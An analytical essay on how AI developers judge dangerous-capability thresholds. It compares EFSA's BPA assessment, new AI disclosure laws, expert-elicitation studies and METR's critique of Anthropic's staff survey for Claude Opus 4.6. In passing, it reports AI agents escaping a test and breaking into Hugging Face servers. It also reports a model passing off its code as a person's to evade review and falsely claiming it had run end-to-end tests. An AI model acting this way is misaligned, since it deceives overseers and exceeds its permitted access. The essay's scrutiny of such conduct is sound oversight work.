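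BfR also criticised EFSA's selection of evidence. EFSA had set its rules for including studies in advance, in a protocol it had put to public consultation, and it mostly considered work from 2013 to 2018. Fixing the rules early prevents scientists from picking the studies they like, but BfR thought EFSA had neglected relevant older and newer work. BfR also noted that the mice in the key study had lived in polycarbonate cages. Polycarbonate is made from BPA, so the mice had probably taken in more BPA than the researchers gave them.

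The third objection was to how EFSA converted doses from mice to people. EFSA used measurements of BPA in the blood of only one or two mice at a time, over one hour. BfR preferred two studies that followed enough animals for 24 hours, and calculated that EFSA's choice alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low. Correcting for that would raise the limit from 0.2 to between 2 and 20 nanograms, still far below BfR's 200. The rest of the gap comes from which harmful effect each agency chose and how it allowed for uncertainty.

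EMA had an interest in the question because BPA can get into medicines from their packaging and from manufacturing equipment. It commented on EFSA's draft, and the two agencies met in November 2022. In their joint report, EMA (2023) accepted that BPA had increased Th17 cells in mice, but it wanted direct evidence from the studies themselves that such an increase leads to disease. EFSA considered it enough for the evidence as a whole to point to a causal link. Its experts had put a probability on that link, but an agency that requires direct evidence will not accept a probability in its place, however carefully elicited.

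EFSA and EMA would still have disagreed if EFSA had dropped the immune effect. EFSA had also found effects on sperm, ovaries and uric acid at doses no more than seven times the dose for the immune effect. A limit based on one of these would have been at most about 2 nanograms. EMA did not accept the sperm and ovary results either, because the studies had not shown that the animals became less fertile.

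One of EMA's arguments was weaker. It noted that Europeans have far more BPA in their urine than they would if they consumed only the amount EFSA now considered safe, and took this as a reason to doubt that such small amounts matter. But high levels show only that people are exceeding the limit, and evidence that those people are unharmed would be needed to show that it is too strict.

### The ban and the question that stayed open

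On April 19, 2023, EFSA published its opinion together with the joint reports on its disagreements with EMA and BfR. EFSA and EMA concluded in their report that they could not agree on a limit because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. EFSA and BfR also attributed their disagreement to their different tools and methods, according to COT, the UK government's advisory committee on toxicity.

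The public heard about the new limit and the dispute at the same time. The news agency AFP headlined its article *EU watchdogs disagree about health risk of Bisphenol A* (2023). The article also reported that a French consumer group had responded to EFSA's opinion by calling for a ban on all bisphenols.

The European Commission acted on EFSA's opinion in December 2024 by banning BPA in most materials that touch food, including can linings, plastic bottles and kitchenware. Most manufacturers had 18 months to comply, and some had three years. The Commission did not have to decide which agency's number was right, because a ban reduces exposure whether the safe level is 0.2 or 200 nanograms. The ban did not cover medicine packaging.

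The dispute showed readers exactly where the agencies disagreed. A reader can reject EFSA's limit because they share EMA's view of evidence, without distrusting EFSA's experts. Readers who prefer EFSA's view can still see how much the limit depends on one measurement in a few mice. The agencies' reports did not settle whether more Th17 cells in mice mean more disease in people, and further discussion among the same experts probably would not either. Repeating the mouse study with BPA-free cages and tested feed would at least answer BfR's complaint about the unknown dose.

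The new version of Article 30 would probably not have resolved the dispute, because ECHA's classifications concern whether a chemical is hazardous and these agencies disagreed mainly about the dose at which the chemical becomes harmful.

AI threshold judgements can have the same problem. Suppose one group of experts counts a model as able to replace a researcher if it can do most of a researcher's tasks, while another requires it to run a whole project alone. Averaging their probabilities would give a number that fits neither definition. A joint report would show that the groups first need to agree on a definition.

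### What AI laws require

By late 2026, four sets of rules required large AI developers to tell outsiders something about how they judge dangerous capabilities.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies to disclose the most about their reasoning. It is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Before releasing one of the most capable models, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why the risks are acceptable, describes the conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how the company decided to go ahead and whether outsiders contributed. The company must also use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

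These requirements resemble parts of EFSA's technical support document. However, companies may express the risk in words, such as "moderate", and the code does not require them to report individual experts' answers or to record dissent. The full report goes only to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they set and assess capability thresholds. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which third parties took part, so they can comply by disclosing that none did. If they remove text to protect trade secrets or public safety, they must describe the kind of information removed and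 the reason, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This helps anyone who later needs to reconstruct a judgement, but the law does not require developers to have written down their reasons.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Incident reports come after something has gone wrong, so they are little help in checking the judgement that a model was safe to release.

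Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. How much these audits reveal about threshold judgements will depend on what the auditors check. If they check only whether a company followed its own policy, Anthropic's judgement on Mythos Preview would probably pass, because one officer made the decision, as the policy allowed. An auditor who could also ask for the question, the evidence and each person's answer would find that Anthropic had not published most of them and might never have recorded some.

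None of these rules requires a company to state the probability that its model has crossed a threshold. A regulator could fairly easily require existing reports to include that probability, the range of experts' answers and any dissent. The main objection is that companies might then consult only experts who agree with them. Publishing how they chose the experts, as EFSA does, would make such selection easier to notice.

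### Whether insiders can dissent

Outside auditors arrive late and see what the company shows them, so early warnings of a bad judgement will often have to come from employees. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

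The researchers disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said he had been told he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR, and that OpenAI had given him no further details. He said that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident in July, when a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term interests.

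Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. OpenAI has good reasons to protect some information even from well-meaning employees, and an outside evaluator does not need to see everything. As far as either side has disclosed, the dispute was not about a threshold judgement. But the researchers feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement, and that could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible.

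EFSA's panel members are in a much stronger position to write a minority opinion, because most have jobs elsewhere and do not depend on EFSA for a salary. Their employers could still pressure them, although EU law prohibits employers and member states from giving them instructions that conflict with their independence.

California's SB 53 protects employees of AI companies who are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks when they report problems. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger or breaking the law. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. The EU code commits its signatories not to retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks.

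These protections fit an employee who has discovered a danger better than one who merely disagrees. Suppose a company's leaders put the chance that a model has crossed a threshold at 5%, and a researcher who helped assess it puts the chance at 30%. The researcher may not be able to show a specific danger or a broken rule, and may not want to accuse anyone. SB 53 also does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients to whom disclosures are protected.

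A minority opinion would suit this researcher better, because it treats disagreement as a normal part of the assessment. A company could promise in its safety framework that anyone who took part in a threshold judgement can add a short dissent to the system card, with a probability and reasons, after a check for dangerous or secret details. It could also give employees a written list of what they may discuss with each evaluator. With this list, OpenAI could have pointed to the rule it believed the researchers had broken, and the researchers would have known the rule beforehand.

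## Structured expert studies of AI capability and risk so far

Several research groups have run formal expert elicitations about AI. Most asked how much harm AI might cause, and only one came close to asking what someone setting a capability threshold needs to know.

### What solving a puzzle says about crime

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, studied what a model's score on a hacking test implies about real attacks. The team chose five puzzles of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles that lists the fastest human team's time for each. For each of the five, cybersecurity experts assumed it was the hardest puzzle a model could solve and estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed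 in creating malware for an attack on a large company. They started from professional forecasters' estimate of 25% for a group without a model.

The team invited 20 experts. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after the first hour. The team later excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The published table has five complete sets of answers and two partial ones.

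The online workshop lasted two hours and followed the IDEA protocol, with the experts in two separate groups. For each puzzle they had seven and a half minutes to read a description and answer, five minutes for discussion and two and a half minutes to answer again. The final answers average out as follows:

| Fastest human time for the hardest puzzle solved | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
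| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% | 28% |
| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% | 36% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% | 35% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% | 48% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% | 58% |

Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware involves many connected problems, which isolated puzzles don't test, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. If a company had set its threshold at a doubling of the success rate to 50%, Group A would have put the strongest model well above it and Group B well below.

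The discussions may have widened this gap. On the last puzzle, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to consider how realistic the puzzle was rather than how hard it was. But the groups' private answers already differed on the second puzzle, after only one short discussion, so the groups may have differed from the start. There were too few people to tell these explanations apart. Showing each group the other's reasons before the final answers would have helped.

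The question also left open several points that experts asked about: how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. EFSA's drafters would have settled these in advance. Each expert gave a single probability without a range, so readers can't tell how sure anyone was. Some experts also felt pushed to raise their answers from one puzzle to the next because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and recommend more detailed scenarios and more time.

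### Fifty estimates from each expert

In December 2025 SaferAI published a much larger exercise. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, argue that developers' capability thresholds measure only a source of risk, when what matters is the harm. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of representative attacks.
2. Break each attack into parts that someone can estimate.
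3. Estimate each part for a world without AI.
4. Choose test results that could indicate how much AI helps.
5. Ask experts how each part would change at each level of test result.
6. Combine the answers by simulation into a range for the total harm.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the yearly damage is the product of the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

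Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of the attack's ten parts at each of five levels of AI ability. Each estimate consisted of the IDEA protocol's four numbers and a reason. After an online discussion, the experts repeated all 50, so each person gave 400 numbers and 100 reasons over weeks or months. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part.

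Some answers suggest that the experts had too much work. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of ability, and may have been taking a shortcut or may have believed that the tests were uninformative.

The experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. But the model multiplies these estimates together, so a large disagreement about one of them produces a proportionally large disagreement about the total.

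SaferAI had no true answers against which to test the experts' calibration. It instead checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as people should if they take their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some evidently adjusted their ranges far better than others. This check doesn't measure accuracy, and all nine experts could still have been wrong about the risk.

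### Forecasts that met a real result

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, compared experts' answers with the result of a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Active Site randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models from mid-2025. The trial's design is close to the imaginary experiment that would turn OpenAI's biology threshold into a question that can be answered.

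Before the results came in, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete all three tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The 77 were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
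| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the two groups were about equal in size, five people succeeded without language models and four with them. These numbers are too small to rule out a slight benefit. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for the models' effect of 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. But the medians for all 77 forecasters imply a rise of about 15 points, far outside that range. If the threshold had been a rise of 10 points, this panel would probably have judged that the models had crossed it.

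The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated how many novices would succeed without a model. They expected 30% to do so, and expected models to add another 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between the groups are noisy. Still, a company that wants to know how much a model helps beginners should include on its panel people who have seen beginners fail at laboratory work.

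Experts made the opposite mistake about written tests, underestimating how soon models would do well on them. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of them thought no model would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

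*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) similarly reports that people with limited training in biology could perform at or above expert level on computer-based tasks with a language model's help. Experts therefore predicted that models would pass the tests later than they did, but expected too much of mid-2025 models in laboratory work. A company can't correct both errors by raising or lowering all its experts' estimates.

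The institute also asked about risk. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. A model had matched them by the time of the later survey, yet the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two results may not conflict, because the surveys had different samples and slightly different definitions, but they are a reason to be careful with experts' estimates of what the risk would be if models reached a given capability.

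Those risk forecasts also varied widely. In the later survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. After respondents learned the trial's results and saw one another's forecasts, the range narrowed and the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The trial gave them good reason to expect less from mid-2025 models, but it didn't measure how many people want to cause an epidemic.

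### Language models as substitute experts

SaferAI's other eight cyber models needed far more answers than its experts could give, so it had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security specialists. On the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from an AI model that could solve a harder task, although by definition that model could solve the easier ones too. SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers from the nine models for decisions.

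Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, propose using a language model to simulate expert panels when a human panel would be too slow or expensive. Five simulated experts, all running on the same model, go through two Delphi rounds, and a simulated mediator summarises their answers between rounds. Repeating SaferAI's pilot this way with GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

To test the panel's accuracy, Lorenz and Fritz hid one score at a time in tables of published benchmark results. For Cybench, the panel was given the scores of 15 AI systems and estimated the score of a sixteenth from its description. In the February version of the paper, the correlations between estimated and actual scores on three benchmarks ranged from 0.87 to 0.95. Memory doesn't explain this accuracy, because when the two models had to recall the Cybench scores without the table, their errors averaged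 19 and 13 percentage points, compared with about 5 with it.

But predicting a missing score in a table of benchmark results is much easier than making a threshold judgement. One simulated expert guessed that GPT-4o would score about 30% because it was probably weaker than a model with 38% and clearly stronger than one with 22.5%. On another benchmark, BountyBench, the panels reached a correlation of about 0.82 using only the pattern of the other numbers, without the names of the systems or the test. A threshold judgement usually concerns a model stronger than any in the table and an ability that no benchmark measures directly.

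The judges were also AI models, like the systems they judged. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 made similar predictions, which Lorenz and Fritz take as a sign that the estimates reflect the tasks rather than quirks of either model. But the two may also agree because they learned from much the same public writing about AI. If that writing overrates some models, both judges will too, and their agreement will look like confirmation. The problem would be worse if a company used a model to judge its own successor, because similar training could leave both with the same blind spots. Researchers could start by checking whether each judge overrates or underrates its own developer's models.

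Agreement with human experts is also less impressive than it sounds. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 differed from Group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, but the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 differed from Group B by at least 11.6. Its answers were close to only one group's, and nobody knows whether that group was right.

For the ransomware model, the panels differed most about how many attacks there would be if AI could solve the hardest tasks:

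| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker each year | Attempts each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

The last column multiplies the panels' medians, so it is only a rough guide. The two simulated panels' estimates differed by a factor of almost 19, even though both panels named the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. Opus 4.1's estimates were also far above the human experts' on these questions, whereas those of Sonnet 4.5, from the same company, were below the human experts' in SaferAI's study. A company could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming estimate by choosing which model to use.

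A simulated panel's answer also looks more certain than it is. Answers from specialists running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round but by only 0.5 after the mediator's summary, which makes the specialists more like one expert answering five times than five experts. When the same specialist ran on different models, its answers differed by 4.8 points before the summary and 4.4 after it. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round answers and the differences between models.

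Their most useful result came from simulated experts misreading a question about ransomware. The question stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers intended, but four of the five specialists in each simulated panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000. The fifth specialist on the Opus panel read the question correctly and answered $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after learning that the others' estimates were lower. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all the simulated experts started close to $550,000.

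This suggests that simulated panels are a good way to test questions before putting them to people. For a few dollars, a company could find out which words are ambiguous, though it would still need people to make the judgements.

### Risk estimates and threshold judgements

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the furthest from a threshold judgement. In a three-round Delphi study, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, they gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. "Catastrophe" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy, so two experts could give the same number while imagining very different events. Saeri and colleagues say that the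 figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The figures may help a government set priorities, but they don't show whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

SaferAI's studies are closer, but they estimate how much harm would follow from a given level of model ability. Those estimates would help a company's leaders decide where to set a threshold. If they could accept a criminal success rate of 40% but not 50%, for instance, the pilot's averages would put the threshold just below the four-hour puzzle. They would then need other evidence to determine whether a new model could solve that puzzle.

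Only the forecasts of the laboratory trial were about the ability itself, and a company could copy that exercise almost unchanged. Before each trial, it would ask a mixed panel to forecast the success rates with and without the model, as ranges. If it had to decide on a release before the trial ended, it could use the panel's forecasts as a provisional judgement, and the result would later show how accurate they were. Experts may also be easier to recruit for a short list of questions than for SaferAI's 50 estimates. When the institute went back to its 77 forecasters three months later, 65 answered again.

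## The staff survey behind the Claude Opus 4.6 judgement, audited and redone

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, which was the threshold at the time. It based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The judgement is a good one to check against EFSA's procedure because METR later reviewed it with access to the survey questions and other private evidence.

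### Five worrying answers out of sixteen

Anthropic asked the 16 respondents whether better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model) could turn Opus 4.6 into a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace such a researcher.

Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives both the first answers and the final count, "0 of 16". The February risk report, which used the same survey to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated R&D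 was very low, gives only the final count.

Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. It also published the report on sabotage risks that its policy would have required if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, so a wrong judgement would have done less damage. Anthropic also had evidence beyond the survey. It looked at how staff used the model in their work and found a significant number of real tasks that the model failed but an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

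The survey would have failed EFSA's first check because respondents were answering about different jobs. According to the card, they judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher "in their domain", which could mean maintaining infrastructure for one person and designing experiments for another. The two who said "already" and the eleven who said "unlikely" could therefore all have been right. Anthropic's threshold covers entry-level research in general, so somebody still had to decide how many kinds of job the model must be able to do.

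Contacting only the five also biased the count. Suppose that 4 of 16 people believe a model could replace a junior colleague, and that a quarter of each group misreads the question and ticks the wrong box. One of the 4 then ticks "unlikely" and three of the other 12 tick "likely", which makes six "likely" answers. If the company contacts only those six, it finds the three misreadings and reports three believers, missing the one who ticked "unlikely". Contacting all 16 would have given the correct count of four.

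An answer of "unlikely" can also be inconsistent with a respondent's other answers. Respondents estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. If someone reported a 700% gain and still answered "unlikely", those answers would have been as puzzling as the ones Anthropic followed up on, but the card mentions no follow-up for that reason.

### What METR found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the risk report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion. METR called an issue "significant" if it added meaningful uncertainty and "minor" if it was very unlikely to matter to the key conclusion.

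One significant problem was the answer scale, whose lowest option on the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought replacement was practically impossible had to tick the same box as one who gave it a 45% chance. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, Anthropic could have reported the same result. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write any percentage.

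METR also found that the survey's wording favoured ruling out the threshold, though it considered this minor. The title named ASL-4, the safety level that Anthropic associated with the threshold, and the opening line told staff that their answers were a main input to the decision. The table with the most important question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so staff learned what the company expected before they gave their own view.

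The selective follow-up was another minor issue, because people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw only summaries of the five conversations, but had no reason to think the pressure had been strong.

A more serious mistake came from the conversations, in which one of the five participants never directly answered that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR rated this mistake as significant. It wrote that an accurate summary would be that one participant did not directly answer and the other 15 gave a chance below 50% after the follow-up. The risk report also left out the word "modest", which the survey used to describe the scaffolding improvements. This made the result sound slightly stronger, because staff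 had not ruled out what a major improvement might achieve.

The survey had no separate question about how much the tools could improve in three months. This was one of the main uncertainties, because an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance on one of Anthropic's tests, from a 190-fold speedup to 427-fold, and some respondents thought that sufficiently powerful scaffolding would already make the model a replacement.

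METR doubted that any survey of this kind could be well calibrated, since its own trial had shown how badly programmers misjudge the effect of AI on their work. It was especially sceptical about asking people how much more a model could do with better tools when they had not used the model for long. It also considered having only 16 responses a minor weakness.

METR also raised two significant issues with Anthropic's argument, separate from the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model unable to automate AI research could not automate weapons research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. It also pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing every researcher. If models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction,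 progress might accelerate enough to be dangerous, and a survey about replacement would not detect this.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a risky field of science. With only the evidence in the risk report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

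Most of that outside evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its judgement. METR's agreement in May is a good reason to believe the judgement was right, but it does not show that the survey was an adequate basis for that judgement in February. The risk report described the model both as "far from" being able to fully automate the work and as "not at (or very close to)" that point. These phrases could mean quite different probabilities, and the survey could not show which was closer to what the staff believed, because its scale stopped at 50%.

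### The terms of the review

METR started its review on March 6, sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14, and published on May 8. Anthropic checked the text before publication because the two organisations had a mutual confidentiality agreement. It removed nothing, but if it had removed sensitive information, METR could have told readers that something was missing.

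Anthropic also had the right to veto the whole review. METR accepted this because the process was still a pilot, and wants future agreements to cover only redactions. A veto is worse for readers than a redaction because they cannot see the reviews a company has blocked. In this case they might have noticed a veto, since METR was free to say throughout that a review was under way. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes agreements for a later project, covering several companies, that gave the companies no right to approve publication.

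METR wrote two versions of its review. The original covers the risk report as it stood on April 27. The other takes into account two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make, which were to make clear that one person had never answered directly and to restore the word "modest". METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. The corrections would make the report more accurate, but they could not show what the staff would have said on a better scale.

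METR's review therefore did what a reviewer can do once a survey is finished. EFSA has someone check the plan before the organisers question any experts, and a reviewer at that stage could have fixed the answer scale in a few minutes. Anthropic published its next risk report, in August, without even a late review of this kind. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an external review but had not.

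### How many worried employees are too many

Anthropic did not set a rule in advance for which survey result would show that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. It only expected that a model above the threshold would get many positive answers from staff in most or all departments.

Anthropic did have a rule for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. It recruited 18 people, mainly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool, and they spent more than two hours testing the model on their own work. The company would rule out that the model had reached the threshold if both fewer than half of them believed it could completely automate a junior researcher's job and their median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. None believed it could, although two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats. Their median estimate of the gain was twofold.

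Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that a company could satisfy this rule while its model had a large chance of being above the threshold. He argued that if even a quarter of the staff thought a model could automate a junior researcher, that would be a lot of evidence that it might. He wanted a lower limit, the exact questions, and at least a week or two of access for respondents before they answered.

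A calculation with invented numbers supports him. Suppose an employee says "yes" 40% of the time when a model really can replace a junior researcher and 10% of the time when it can't, and that the chance of a replacement was 10% before the survey. Each "yes" then multiplies the odds by 4, and each "no" multiplies them by two-thirds:

| "Yes" answers out of 16 | Chance that the model is above the threshold | Result under the majority rule |
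|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | Ruled out |
| 5 | 57% | Ruled out |
| 7 | 98% | Ruled out |

These percentages are too extreme because the calculation treats colleagues' answers as independent, when they share experiences and talk to one another. But a majority rule makes sense only if staff who see a replacement recognise it more than half the time, and Anthropic had no evidence of that.

Five of the 16 first answers about Opus 4.6 (31%) were worrying. The first answers would have satisfied the November rule without any follow-up, since the median productivity gain was again twofold, but they would have exceeded a limit of a quarter on worrying answers. Anthropic could have published them as its result and argued openly about how much weight the five worrying ones should get.

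Greenblatt agreed with Anthropic's overall judgement on Opus 4.5, as METR did on Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, also thought the company was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but he thought its system for deciding this had broken down and that every other company's system was worse. None of these critics thought Anthropic had missed a dangerous model, but they objected that they could not have detected such a mistake from its published evidence.

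### What EFSA's steps would have caught

Most of the faults in the survey correspond to a step in the agencies' procedure:

| Fault | Step that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|
| Respondents judged different jobs | Checking word by word that the question has one true answer |
| Some had a different threshold in mind | Training and a practice question |
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | Private quartiles, or EFSA's probability scale |
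| The title and table heading were leading | Review of the plan before anyone answers |
| Only five people had to explain themselves | Discussion of everyone's answers |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as negative | Experts' approval of the recorded result |
| The risk report left out "modest" | A result report with the exact question |
| All respondents worked for Anthropic | Choosing the panel by profile |
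| No rule for reading the result | Criteria agreed with decision-makers beforehand |

The last row is generous to EFSA. Its pesticide experts also had to judge a threshold without knowing how much certainty the managers required.

Sixteen experts is already plenty by EFSA's standards, so its procedure would not have led to METR's recommendation of a larger sample. That advice makes more sense for a survey meant to represent all of a company's departments. For a judgement about one well-defined quantity, Anthropic would gain more from replacing half the respondents with outsiders than from adding more.

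Following every step would still have left some faults. Experts in an elicitation answer the question that decision-makers set, so if replacement is the wrong thing to worry about, they will still carefully estimate its probability. EFSA's scientists do have to write down how a quantity leads to harm, and a reviewer of that document might have asked about acceleration without replacement. But managers choose where to put the threshold.

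The procedure also cannot make up for experience that nobody has. Some of the use behind the survey did not involve the final version of Opus 4.6, and no one had yet worked with the tools that might exist three months later. An elicitor could have made the staff give wider ranges to reflect this, but the true value could still have fallen outside those ranges if nearly everyone misjudged the model in the same direction, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

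### The survey after February

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for Claude Mythos Preview in April:

| Model | Respondents | First answers suggesting a replacement now or within three months | Follow-up | Rule set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18, mostly heavy users | None, but two "near-complete" | None described | Fewer than half |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16, from a wider range of roles | 5 | With those five | None |
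| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 18 | 5 | None | None reported |

The April survey was better in one respect, because Anthropic published the first answers without talking anyone out of them. But the company again did not publish the full questionnaire or each person's probability. It had received METR's list of disagreements on March 25, 13 days before it published the card, which may have been too late to change a survey already under way.

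The survey had also become less relevant because the threshold was now the ability to replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers, or an AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress. A question about entry-level staff bears on either only indirectly. If most employees thought a model could not replace a junior colleague, it presumably could not replace all the researchers and engineers, but the company would learn little about the new threshold from the opposite result.

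Five of 16 people (31%) gave worrying first answers about Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) did so about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described as a striking leap over it. The respondents may have been different people, and samples this small could easily hide a real change. But a survey that gives such similar results for one model and a much stronger one is not much use for noticing that a threshold is getting close.

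By June the survey no longer had its own section. The AI research chapter in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 has sections on examples of the model's shortcomings, examples of its use inside the company, internal measures of acceleration and outside testing. In one of the five examples of shortcomings, the model tried to pass off its own code as a person's to avoid a second review. In another, it said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. Readers can learn more about the model's weaknesses from such examples than from a count of survey answers, but they cannot learn how many employees would disagree with the conclusion that the model remained "well below" the company's engineers.

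For some models, the company could rely on a comparison with an earlier one. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not exceed its most capable model, and that Claude Opus 5, released in July, was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. EFSA allows this kind of reuse, but any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over to the new one.

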